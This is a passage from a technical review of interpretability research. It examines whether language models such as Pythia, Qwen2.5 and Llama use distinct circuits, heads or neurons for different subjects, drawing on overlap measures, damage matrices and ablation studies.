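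| Model | Overlap within a condition | Overlap between conditions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.016 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.019 |

On its own, the 0.366 for the largest model would suggest that rare and common words use largely different circuits. But two samples from the same condition reach only 0.385. One way to combine the chance level and the ceiling is to calculate how far the measured overlap lies from one to the other:

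$$\frac{J_{\text{between}} - J_{\text{chance}}}{J_{\text{within}} - J_{\text{chance}}}$$

The circuits in this model contain about 2,300 of 80,581 connections, so the overlap expected by chance is 0.014. The overlap between conditions is about 95% of the way from chance to the ceiling. The remaining gap is small but probably real, since the confidence intervals exclude zero in all five models. Word frequency does influence which connections ACDC keeps.

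A ceiling can also be misleading if the pool of candidates is small, because random sets will overlap heavily too. When Sheng and Fu extracted a circuit twice from the same model, the top ten groups of connections overlapped at 0.78 to 0.80. In the sparse model, random sets of the same size overlapped almost as much, at 0.75 to 0.77.

### Overlap and shared function

Even a carefully calibrated overlap score only describes which parts matter. Hanna and colleagues tested whether it also predicts what the parts can do. For each task they took the smallest circuit they had found that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. They then ran that circuit on the other tasks, which means that they left its connections intact and replaced what flowed through all the others with activations from altered prompts. Their measure, faithfulness, is

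$$F = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

where $m$ is the performance with only the circuit intact, $b$ is the whole model's performance on the original prompts, and $b'$ is its performance on the altered prompts. A circuit that does everything the whole model does scores 1, and one that contributes nothing scores 0. For comparisons between tasks, they expressed the result relative to the score of the task's own circuit.

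Overlap predicted faithfulness across tasks fairly well, with a correlation of 0.86 for components and 0.83 for connections. But much of that correlation came from the extremes, where circuits with almost nothing in common failed on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones succeeded. In the middle range, the prediction failed.

The clearest case involves two tasks that resemble factual recall. The model completes "Tirana, the capital of" with the country in one, and "diamonds, and other" with a category such as "gems" in the other. Their circuits have a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict this difference. The category circuit was much larger, which probably explains why it also worked moderately well on several other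 tasks. Two variants of a task about comparing years had a similar overlap, 0.64, and each variant's circuit worked well on the other.

It also matters which connections the circuits share. On verb agreement, the circuits Hanna and colleagues found with the older gradient method failed completely until they contained 1,000 connections. The methods that succeeded with fewer all gave a high score to the connection from the input to the first MLP block. So a circuit can closely resemble a working one and still fail because it lacks a single connection.

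Low overlap is not conclusive either. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes a search that penalises overlap with circuits it has already found. On common test tasks, the search found several sparse circuits that each performed the same task but had very little in common. So even if a search finds different circuits for chemistry and geography, the model might be able to use either circuit for either subject, like the early and deep routes that Hochman and colleagues found for single facts.

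In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that their circuits for rare and common words differ in structure but carry out the same computation, a mismatch they call phantom specialization. In every model except the smallest, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99% or more of the circuits' performance. The researchers also added the connections that ACDC had selected for only one condition to those common to all five. This raised accuracy on the other conditions by 81–97% as much as on the condition the added connections came from. Finally, they copied the model's internal state at the last token from one prompt into another. In the four larger models, the answer followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same frequency band.

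The transfer was slightly imperfect. The added connections improved accuracy more in their own condition, by 0.016 to 0.029. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to their ablation method, since the advantage disappeared when they set activations to zero instead. In the three largest models, however, zeroing left so little accuracy that an advantage would have been hard to detect, which makes the swapped internal states better evidence.

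It is uncertain how far the conclusion extends to subjects. The copying rule is the same for rare and common words by design, so we would expect a single mechanism. Chemistry and geography need different stored facts, so different circuits for them could reflect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues also studied connections between whole components and did not test whether rare and common words use different features inside those components. Still, their result means that a researcher who finds different circuits for two subjects has to show that the difference affects what the circuits can do.

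### The damage matrix

Running one subject's circuit on another subject tests whether the circuit is sufficient. A damage matrix tests whether it is necessary. Let $P_j$ be the model's accuracy on subject $j$, and $P_j^{(-i)}$ its accuracy on the same prompts after the researcher has ablated the parts found for subject $i$. The damage is

$$D_{ij} = P_j - P_j^{(-i)}$$

with one row for each set of ablated parts and one column for each subject tested. The baseline, $R_{ij}$, is the average damage from ablating several random sets with the same number and type of parts, ideally from the same layers. In the following invented example, the model has 200 important features for each subject, and the numbers are percentage points of lost accuracy.

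| Features ablated | Chemistry | Geography | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry's 200 | 45 | 20 | 18 |
| Geography's 200 | 21 | 50 | 24 |
| History's 200 | 17 | 22 | 40 |
| Random 200 (average) | 5 | 8 | 6 |

Subtracting the last row from the first leaves a net damage of 40 points to chemistry, 12 to geography and 12 to history. The specificity gap is the net damage to a subject from its own parts minus the average net damage those parts do to the other subjects. With $n$ subjects, this is

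$$G_i = (D_{ii} - R_{ii}) - \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} (D_{ij} - R_{ij})$$

The gap for chemistry is 40 − 12 = 28 points. The same calculation gives 25 for geography and 21 for history. If the model used one shared mechanism, the net damage in chemistry's row would be about 40 in every column and the gap would be close to zero. If the mechanisms were fully separate, the row would be 40, 0, 0 and the gap would be 40. The baseline affects the gap because random ablation lowers geography by 8 points and chemistry by 5. If it lowered every subject equally, the baseline would cancel out.

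In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules to test whether their method would detect separate mechanisms if a model had them. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a token from earlier in the prompt or give an answer it had memorised during training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads in the later layers impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers did the reverse. A damage matrix for these six models would show heavy damage on the diagonal and little elsewhere.

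They then ran the same circuit search on these six models. Overlap averaged 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can evidently detect a real separation, at least in small models where the separation is very clean. But 0.211 is above the 0.141 expected from circuit size alone, so the circuits for two subjects with separate mechanisms might overlap somewhat more than random sets of the same size.

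### Errors that distort the gap

If a researcher measures damage on the same prompts used to score the features, the gap between chemistry and geography will be too large. Some features will have scored highly on those chemistry prompts by chance, so ablating the selected features harms those prompts more than it would harm new ones. The geography prompts show no such effect. A model without any chemistry features could therefore seem to have them. Measuring damage on prompts that were not used to select the features avoids this problem.

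The number of features removed also matters. If the researcher removes so many that accuracy falls to zero on every subject, the gap mostly reflects how accurate the model was on each subject before ablation. Repeating the test with 50, 100 and 200 features, for example, shows whether the gap depends on the choice of $k$. Differences in starting accuracy also make losses hard to compare. A loss of 20 points is a third of the model's accuracy if it began at 60%, but less than a quarter if it began at 90%. Researchers can limit this problem by using only prompts that the model answers correctly before ablation or by dividing each loss by the starting accuracy.

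Redundancy of the kind Hochman and colleagues found can hide damage altogether, so small damage in the matrix is weaker evidence than large damage.

A gap of 28 points also has more than one explanation. Some of chemistry's 200 features may be needed for every subject and others only for chemistry, or each feature may matter a lot for chemistry and a little for everything else. Splitting the set can help distinguish these explanations. The researcher first ablates the features that chemistry shares with another subject, then separately ablates those that appear in no other subject's set. If the second group holds chemistry's content, ablating it should lower performance only on chemistry.

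Sheng and Fu ran the ablation test on proofs, some of which needed a single rule while others combined several. In the sparse model, they ablated the parts that appeared in the circuit for a combined proof but in none of the circuits for its individual rules. Accuracy on the combined proofs fell from between 97.5% and 100% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher. They also compared the effect of ablating smaller groups of these parts with that of ablating other parts of the circuit matched by type, layer and score. The damage was more selective on some tasks than on others, so the result for the full set does not show that every part in it is specific to combined proofs.

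## Whether attention heads and layers form a shared bottleneck

If ablating one attention head or layer makes a model fail at chemistry, geography and history together, that part is a shared bottleneck, and the subjects can't have fully separate circuits. Venkatesh reports something close to this in two Qwen2.5 models, where ablating the attention heads in the first layer (layer 0) removed nearly all factual recall. It is much less clear that this layer's role is specific to facts.

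### The first layer of Qwen2.5

Venkatesh tested three Qwen2.5 models and three Pythia models on the 493 facts, using only the facts that each model got right. The test removed the most important heads first and continued until accuracy had fallen by 80%. Larger models get harder facts right, which could distort a comparison between sizes, so Venkatesh repeated the test on the facts that all three models in a family got right (84 for Pythia and 230 for Qwen2.5).

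| Model | Facts known | Ablations needed, model's own facts | Ablations needed, family's common facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 91 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 265 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 357 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 267 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 299 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 330 | 1 | 1 |

Pythia-160M has only 144 heads, so the test had to remove almost all of its attention to reach 135. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the single ablation that mattered was removing all the heads in layer 0, which cut accuracy by 97.2% in the 1.5B model and 92.8% in the 7B model. The same ablation cut accuracy by only 36.4% in the 0.5B model. These percentages are relative to each model's accuracy before ablation. For example, the 1.5B model's accuracy on the 493 facts fell from about 61% to 1.7%.

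Venkatesh does not split any result by domain, although the facts come from ten domains. This hardly matters for the 1.5B model, which kept only about eight facts (1.7% of 493). If the domains are of similar size, the model knew roughly 30 facts in each, so even if all eight remaining facts were about chemistry, it would still have lost most of its chemistry facts. The 7B model kept about 24 facts, so it could have kept a large share of one domain. The 0.5B model lost about 97 facts and kept 170. The totals would be the same whether that loss was spread evenly or covered three whole domains and part of a fourth.

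The Pythia results are harder to use because two of the figures seem to conflict. Ablating layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B reportedly removed all of its accuracy on the 357 facts it knew, but ablating any single layer removed no more than 30% of its accuracy on the 84 common facts. The 84 facts should be among the 357, so ablating layer 16 should have removed all accuracy on them too. Both figures can't be right unless the two runs scored answers differently.

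When the test switched to facts that even the smallest model knows, the most important head was in layer 23 instead of layer 12 in Pythia-1.4B, and in layer 16 instead of layer 4 in Pythia-6.9B. Venkatesh interprets this difference as an effect of difficulty, since those facts are presumably easy. If this interpretation is correct, chemistry and geography prompts could depend on different heads simply because one set is harder.

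### Grouped-query attention

Venkatesh attributes the contrast between the families to a difference in how their attention works. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each token up to that point, and the better the match, the more of that token's value it copies. In Pythia, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but use the same keys and values, which saves memory when the model runs. If a layer has $h$ heads and $n_{\text{kv}}$ sets of keys and values, head $i$ computes

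$$\text{Attn}_i = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right) V_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}, \qquad r = \frac{h}{n_{\text{kv}}}$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the size of the head's vectors and the brackets mean rounding down. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 heads and two sets of keys and values in each layer, so $r$ = 6. Heads 0 to 5 use the first set and heads 6 to 11 use the second. When Venkatesh sets one set of values to zero, six heads stop contributing at once. In the 7B model, seven do.

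Part of the contrast therefore comes from how heads are counted. One ablation in Qwen2.5-1.5B removes six of its 336 heads, while Pythia-1.4B requires removing 50 of its 384. Six against 50 is still a large difference, but smaller than one against 50.

Grouped-query attention also doesn't explain why the damage is in layer 0. All 28 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B use it, and Venkatesh reports that ablations in any other layer improved the model's accuracy. The 0.5B model uses it too and depends much less on layer 0. Venkatesh writes in one passage that breaking the 0.5B model's recall takes eight ablations, but gives the number as one in another passage and in the table. Venkatesh also describes a sudden "phase transition" between 0.5B and 1.5B parameters, but if the table is right, recall is equally concentrated at all three model sizes and only its location changes.

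The 97.2% is similarly ambiguous. The text attributes it to a single set of keys and values, but the table attributes it to the whole layer. Both could be true if the other set contributes almost nothing.

The two families also differ in their training data, tokenizer and training procedure, as Venkatesh acknowledges. The prompts differed too, with questions for Qwen2.5 and sentences to complete for Pythia. Other researchers had already found that early attention layers play an unusually large part in recall in Qwen-based models, so the bottleneck could be specific to the Qwen family. Isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require training two otherwise identical models, one with it and one without.

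### Whether the bottleneck is specific to facts

Venkatesh also tested a name-tracking task, in which the model reads "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to" and should continue with "Mary". Layer 0 was just as critical here, even though the answer is in the prompt and the model doesn't have to recall any stored fact. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the right name normally scored 1.37 points higher than the wrong one. With one head ablated, it scored 1.03 points lower, so the model preferred "John". In the 7B model, the right name's advantage shrank from 0.79 to 0.08.

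The two tasks even depend on the same part of the layer. In the 1.5B model, head 6 of layer 0 was the most important head for both. In the 7B model, it was head 0 for facts and head 1 for names, but those two heads use the same values, so ablating either one removes the other. Venkatesh found that ablating a random head in a middle layer did no harm and concluded that the effect was specific to the circuit. This control shows that not every ablation breaks the model, but it does not show that layer 0 serves facts or names in particular. Its importance for both tasks suggests that it does something more basic.

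One shared step may be combining the tokens of a name or phrase. The study of athletes in Pythia 2.8B found that the first two layers do this for names, and a model would need to do it for "Nile River" and probably for ordinary text as well. Every later layer also depends on layer 0's output. When layer 0's heads output zeros, the later layers receive inputs unlike any in training, and they may fail for that reason alone. A direct test would be to ablate the same heads on ordinary text that requires no facts and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

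In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, by contrast, the most important head for facts was in layer 4 and the most important head for names was in layer 23, the last layer. So the two tasks do not always depend on the same layer, even within one model family.

Models without grouped-query attention can also have early heads that serve many purposes. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared 12 tasks in GPT-2 small, including the name-tracking task, verb agreement, gendered pronouns and two kinds of factual recall. For each task they took 100 items, worded each in five ways, and calculated how small changes to every head's weights would affect the model's error. They then looked for directions in these responses that recurred across the items, and compared the directions between tasks. This comparison gives more detail than checking whether two tasks use the same head, because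 a head can serve two tasks through unrelated directions.

Nine heads qualified as universal, all in the first three layers. Zhang and colleagues tested them by keeping only the part of the residual stream that lies along those heads' directions. This raised the right answer's score relative to a wrong one in all 12 tasks, by 1.47 points for capitals of countries, 1.25 for the countries people come from, and between 0.86 and 4.51 for the rest. Keeping a set of 22 random parts instead lowered the relative score in 11 of the 12 tasks. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and its shared heads span three layers, while Qwen2.5 seems to depend on one layer. But in both models, the early heads that recall depends on are not specific to recall.

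### Components that every task needs

Li and Subramani studied this kind of sharing more systematically in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters (two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, and Qwen3-4B). They used six tasks: two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", name tracking, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects described in the prompt, and two sets of science exam questions, one easy and one hard, from the ARC benchmark.

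None of these tasks is a subject area. The ARC questions come closest, since a model needs scientific knowledge to answer them, but even their circuits reveal little about how the model recalls that knowledge. To find these circuits, Li and Subramani compared each question with a version that has the same answer choices in a different order. The correct choice might move from A to C, but the fact needed to answer the question stays the same. The comparison therefore identifies parts that help the model find the right letter, and it can miss the parts involved in recalling the science.

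For each of 1,000 prompts per task, Li and Subramani kept the highest-scoring 10% of parts. A task's circuit consisted of the parts kept for at least half of its prompts. One scoring method was EAP-IG, the averaged-gradient method of Hanna and colleagues. The other was relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the ordinary gradient with one calculated by modified rules. They measured damage on 200 new prompts per task.

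| Average over models and tasks | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each prompt's parts that belong to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Damage beyond random ablation, as a share of normal accuracy | 56% | 11% | 49% | 50% |
| Specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The specificity gap here compares the damage to a task from ablating its own circuit with the average damage from ablating the other tasks' circuits. It uses a column of the damage matrix, whereas the gap defined earlier uses a row. For components under EAP-IG, the gap is almost zero. Ablating the circuit for addition harms name tracking about as much as ablating the circuit for name tracking does. The circuits of different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, compared with about 0.05 for random sets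 of 10% of components.

The gap of almost zero is weaker evidence for one shared mechanism than it seems, because these circuits contain so many MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so each prompt's top 10% contains 24 of them. The model has 26 MLP blocks, and under EAP-IG they made up at least 20 of those 24 components on average in every task. In effect, the method selected nearly all the MLP blocks for every task, and a model without them could hardly do anything. The overlap in the two Gemma models ranged from 0.62 to 1.00, and two of the tasks had identical circuits.

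The other three models are a fairer test because they have more attention heads to choose from. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit shared an average of 26 components with another task's circuit, while 31 were only in the addition circuit and 32 only in the other. That is an overlap of 0.29, compared with about 0.04 for random sets of those sizes. The specificity gap was still close to zero, at −0.6 points. But each circuit contained between 16 and 28 of the model's 28 MLP blocks, so the gap may be small only because the ablation removed too much. When circuits included only the top 1% of components, addition did have a specific circuit in most of the models.

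Addition was also the exception when Li and Subramani separated the components two tasks shared from those exclusive to one. For this test, they used a stricter definition that required a component to appear for every prompt. Ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, ablating the exclusive components hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more, and ablating the shared components did the most damage.

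The finding holds only partly under a second method, RelP. Its average gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models (13.1 and 13.7), while the gaps for the other three models lie between −1.0 and 1.1. Ablating RelP's component circuits also did little more damage than ablating random sets. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by an average of only 0.23, less than half the overlap between different tasks under EAP-IG. The choice of method thus affected the circuit more than the choice of task did, so a study that reports how much the circuits for chemistry and geography overlap would have to show that its answer does not depend on the method. Li and Subramani's result was less sensitive to the type of ablation. When they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros, the component gaps were 1.6 and 6.9 points.

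### What the common components do

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. Li and Subramani did not examine the MLP blocks further, but they recorded which tokens each head attended to on 16 prompts per task. A head in layer 4 sent 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. This pattern, called an attention sink, usually means that the head has nothing in particular to retrieve. A head in layer 15 sent 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, often to the most important words, such as the digits in addition and the names in name tracking. The third head, in layer 9, divided its attention between the start marker and the prompt, and favoured the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

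The layer 15 head is common to many tasks but not trivial, since it seems to find the important words in a prompt, whatever they are. It could attend to "gold" in one prompt and "Nile" in another, which would make it a shared step that operates on different content. Sixteen prompts per task is thin evidence, though, and we can't tell from attention alone what information the head passes on.

Earlier researchers interpreted shared heads more confidently. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that the circuits for name tracking and for a task about coloured objects in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of their attention heads. They took this as evidence that the model uses the same algorithm for both. That is plausible, since the answers to both tasks are already in the prompt. Li and Subramani object that a head could also appear in both circuits because every task needs it, and a comparison of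 two similar tasks can't distinguish these explanations. Their own study includes unrelated tasks, such as addition and science questions, which also shared many components.

Overlap was nevertheless higher for tasks that resemble each other. The two ARC tasks overlapped by 0.76 to 0.96. Under RelP, the colour questions and the science questions overlapped by 0.46 to 0.86, although the colour questions require reading the prompt and the science questions require knowledge. They share a multiple-choice format. Chemistry and geography prompts written in the same format could overlap for the same reason, and two sets of chemistry prompts in different formats could appear to use different circuits.

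### Neurons and features in the same tasks

When Li and Subramani compare individual neurons, the specificity gap rises to nearly 30 points, and overlap between tasks is close to zero except for the two ARC tasks. So the tasks may use the same MLP blocks but depend on different neurons inside them, as one would expect from superposition. The size of the circuits doesn't seem to explain the gap. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for the harder ARC questions contains only about 170 of nearly 240,000 neurons, while the circuit for colours contains almost 7,000. Ablating a task's own neurons still removed 55–72% of the model's accuracy on the ARC and colour tasks, while ablating another task's neurons removed 26–31%.

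But typically only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a given prompt belonged to the task's circuit, and the rest varied from prompt to prompt. If facts behave the same way, a circuit for chemistry would contain the few neurons that most chemistry prompts use and leave out most of the neurons that produce "Au" as the symbol for gold.

Li and Subramani also tested whether features from sparse autoencoders are both specific to a task and stable within it. They used Gemma 2 2B, the only model in the study with suitable autoencoders available. The feature circuits averaged 226 features, roughly a tenth the size of the neuron circuits. They were about as specific (a gap of 28.3% of normal accuracy, against 29.7% for neurons) but only slightly more stable. On average, 17.3% of a prompt's features belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 9.4% of its neurons in the same model, and most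 of that improvement came from addition.

A set of features that recurs across prompts can leave out the features that select the answer. Li and Subramani found 256 features that mattered for at least half of their name-tracking prompts. Ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the top features for each prompt made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely. They concluded that the common features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. The features that recur across prompts about gold, silver and iron could likewise represent the phrase "The chemical symbol for" and have little to do with chemistry.

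### Heads that work for some facts and not others

A model can share an early layer or a set of MLP blocks across subjects and still have specialised heads elsewhere. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, found a head that seemed to specialise in geography. They used prompts that contradicted the model's memory. For example, a prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for the capital of Poland. The model could answer "Warsaw" from memory or "London" from the prompt. They created 62,992 such prompts by combining 248 countries with one another's capitals.

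Yu and colleagues calculated how much each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B favoured the capital the model remembered over the city given in the prompt. They chose head 7 in layer 15 as the "memory head" and multiplied its values by −0.7. With this change, the model gave the remembered capital 4% of the time instead of 43%, and the city in the prompt 86.2% of the time instead of 26%. They also examined the head's weights and found that the words it affects most strongly are largely geographical.

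They then applied the same change to CounterFact, which covers facts from many fields. A prompt might state that Google developed the Apple A5 chip and then ask who created it. This time the model gave fewer answers from the prompt, fewer from memory, and more that matched neither. Yu and colleagues suggest that the head stores memorized facts from only one field, which would explain why the change fails on a mixture.

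This is the most direct sign of a subject-specific head among these studies, but it has several other possible explanations. All the original prompts ask for capitals, so the head could be specific to geography, to the relation "capital of", or to answers that are cities. Yu and colleagues also kept the value of −0.7 that they had tuned on capitals, but the CounterFact prompts have a different form, so a different value might have worked better on them. Multiplying by −0.7 also reverses the head's output instead of just removing it. The drop to 4% therefore shows that the head can push the model away from remembered capitals, but not that the model needs the head to recall them.

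The head might not recall capitals. Its score measured the difference between the two cities, and a head can increase that difference by raising "Warsaw" or by lowering "London". *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) re-examined this work and two related studies. It concluded that heads which promote factual answers do so by suppressing copying in general, and that strengthening them can suppress correct facts too. The geographical words in the memory head's weights fit either explanation, because they show which words the head affects but not whether it raises or lowers them. A plain prompt such as "The capital of Poland is" contains no rival city to copy, so a head that suppresses copying would have little effect on the answer.

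Campregher and colleagues also found that the behaviour of these heads depends on the domain. The heads were more specialised and more sensitive to the category of fact in larger models. This supports Yu and colleagues' suspicion that their head was not a general memory switch. It is weaker evidence that subjects have their own recall heads, because the prompts again contained false statements, and the domain could affect how a model handles a contradiction without affecting how it retrieves a fact.

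Yu and colleagues found that the more often a country appeared in the training data, the more likely the model was to give the remembered capital rather than a conflicting one in the prompt. Some subjects probably contain more famous facts than others, so a head that seems to respond more strongly to geography might be responding to facts that were common in the training data. Comparing chemistry with geography fairly would require facts that appear about equally often.

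Zhang and colleagues avoided the conflict between memory and prompt. Besides the nine universal heads, they found heads in the later layers of GPT-2 small that served one task or a few related tasks. Their factual recall family had two tasks, recalling the capitals of countries and recalling the countries people come from. Keeping only the directions of a single head raised the right answer's score by 0.59 points for capitals and 0.82 for people's countries. On the other ten tasks the effect was close to zero, and the largest change was a drop of 0.11. (The paper's text describes a set of two heads, but its results table lists one.) Another head, in layer 8, raised the score by 0.40 points for capitals, but also by 0.42 on a test of gender bias, which doesn't involve recalling places.

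GPT-2 small therefore seems to have early heads that every task uses and at least one later head that matters almost only for facts. That later head might serve all facts, including chemical symbols, or it might serve only facts about countries, since both factual tasks involve countries and Zhang and colleagues label the head "Country" in their results. Adding a task about chemical symbols to the other 12 would help decide between these possibilities.

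## Whether subjects have their own neurons

An MLP block that serves every subject can still contain neurons that serve only one. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, searched three models for such neurons. They found groups of neurons that a model needs for one language and hardly needs for others, and concluded that there are no comparable groups for academic subjects. Their evidence for languages is strong, but their results for subjects suggest weak specialisation rather than none, and their method was unlikely to detect much stronger specialisation.

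### How Armstrong and colleagues searched

The three models were Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, which have 939,008 neurons between them. The researchers sorted about 1,000 multiple-choice questions into four subjects:

- quantitative (mathematics, physics and formal logic, among others)
- biomedical (biology, anatomy and clinical knowledge, but also chemistry)
- humanities and social sciences (including history, law and economics)
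- elementary science (all the questions from two school science benchmarks)

A question about the symbol for gold would therefore count as biomedical, unless it came from one of the school benchmarks. Elementary science is more a level of difficulty than a subject, and its content overlaps with that of the biomedical group.

The first step was to record how active each neuron was. The models read each question without its answer choices. In a pilot that included the choices, activations at the last token had grouped by the letter the model was about to pick instead of by the content of the question. The activity of neuron $n$ on subject $d$ is its average absolute activation over all tokens and questions:

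$$M_{d,n} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|a_n(x)_t\right|\right]$$

Here $a_n(x)_t$ is the neuron's activation at token $t$ of question $x$, and $T$ is the number of tokens. The second step converts this into a share of the neuron's total activity across the $K$ subjects:

$$\sigma_{d,n} = \frac{M_{d,n}}{\sum_{d'=1}^{K} M_{d',n}}$$

With four subjects, a neuron with no preference has a share of 0.25 for each. Armstrong and colleagues counted a neuron as strongly selective if its share for one subject exceeded 0.60, meaning it was more than 4.5 times as active on that subject as on the average of the other three.

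They then set aside the 0.1% of neurons with the highest overall activity, because removing them harms performance on everything. (*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) also describes a small set of neurons that stay highly active whatever the task.) From the rest, they took the 2% with the highest share for each subject, which is 9,175 neurons in Mistral-7B. They set these neurons to zero while the model answered questions from every subject, then subtracted the damage caused by zeroing a random set of the same size. They drew only one random set per experiment, so the baseline is somewhat uncertain.

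For the comparison with languages, they applied the same steps to English, Spanish and Chinese text and to Python code. Here they measured damage as the rise in the model's prediction error on the text, in nats. A rise of one nat means the typical probability the model gives the correct next token falls by a factor of about 2.7.

| | Four subjects | Three languages and code |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a share above 0.60 | None | 0.65–1.14%, depending on the model |
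| Average damage to the set's own domain, beyond random | 0.121–0.181 (accuracy) | 1.82–3.37 nats |
| Average damage to the other domains, beyond random | 0.031–0.076 (accuracy) | −0.060 to 0.006 nats |
| Highest Jaccard similarity between two sets | 0.0162 | 0.0029 |

Languages are strongly separated. Ablating the Chinese set in Mistral-7B raised the error on Chinese by 8.58 nats more than random ablation did, enough to cut the typical probability of the correct token by a factor of more than 5,000. The error on English rose by 0.013 nats. Ablating a quarter of that set, 2,293 neurons, added 6.09 nats to the error on Chinese.

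The models' activations still contain information about a question's subject, even though subject neurons are missing. A simple classifier could use the activations to identify which of the four subjects a question belonged to, with more than 85% accuracy. Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge*, could distinguish even related domains from a model's hidden states, and *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) predicted a question's subject from patterns of joint activity among neurons.

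Some of this information may come from obvious cues. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) describes one activation dimension that responds to the words "school chemistry" in a prompt, and another that responds to words such as "sulfuric", "iodine" and "calcium". A model could detect these words without storing its chemistry facts in any particular place.

### The explanation from training data

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the contrast to the tokens in the training data. Chinese text and Python code consist largely of different tokens from English prose, so training on Chinese can keep adjusting one group of neurons and leave those used for English mostly unchanged. Questions about cellular respiration and questions about differential equations have similar grammar and much of the same vocabulary, so training on either adjusts many of the same neurons. On this view, a model develops separate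 neurons only for kinds of text that consist largely of different tokens.

This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the training data. They compared already trained models on eight domains that differ in many ways besides their tokens. One could test it by training two small models on the same text, but with the chemistry written in its own script for one of them. If the explanation is right, only that model should develop distinct chemistry neurons.

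They do offer some indirect evidence from 150 school mathematics problems written in English. Ablating the code neurons lowered accuracy on these by 16 to 24 percentage points more than random ablation, while ablating the English neurons made a large difference only in Llama-3.2-3B (13.3 points). Ablating the Chinese neurons lowered Llama's accuracy by 10 points and barely affected the other two models. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that Llama was trained on more mathematics in Chinese, but they did not measure this. With 150 problems, the standard error of each accuracy is about 4 points.

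Languages might also look more separate for a simpler reason. To continue a Chinese text, the model has to produce Chinese tokens, and most of the neurons in the Spanish and Chinese sets are in the final layers, where the model chooses its output. Ablating neurons that only promote Chinese characters would cause enormous damage on Chinese text, whether or not it affected the model's knowledge of facts. Ablation can't hurt a single subject in this way, because the answer is a letter in every subject. The model may well use the same neurons for facts in several languages. Liu and colleagues used English prompts to find neurons for a relation, and switching those neurons off lowered accuracy on that relation in nearly all the other languages they tried.

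### What the activity share can miss

A neuron can be important for chemistry and still have a modest biomedical share, because its activity is averaged over all tokens and most tokens in a chemistry question are ordinary English words. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on chemical terms, which make up 10% of the tokens in biomedical questions, and 0.2 on everything else. Its average activity is 0.38 on biomedical questions and 0.2 on each of the other subjects, so its biomedical share is 0.38/0.98, or 0.39. This is far below 0.60, even though the neuron responds ten times as strongly to chemical terms as to anything else. A neuron with an activation of 2.0 on Chinese text and 0.2 on other text would have a Chinese share of 0.77, because the higher activation would apply to every token in the Chinese text.

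In the three models, 99% of neurons had a highest share of 0.388 or less. No neuron exceeded 0.60, so none was active throughout questions on one subject and nearly silent on others. Some neurons could still respond to particular chemical terms, and combining chemistry with anatomy and clinical knowledge would lower their shares further. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that using four broad subjects could hide finer structure, and that a method based on activity can overlook neurons that matter.

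The share also takes no account of how strongly a neuron is active, as this invented example illustrates.

| Neuron | Activity on biomedical | On each other subject | Biomedical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

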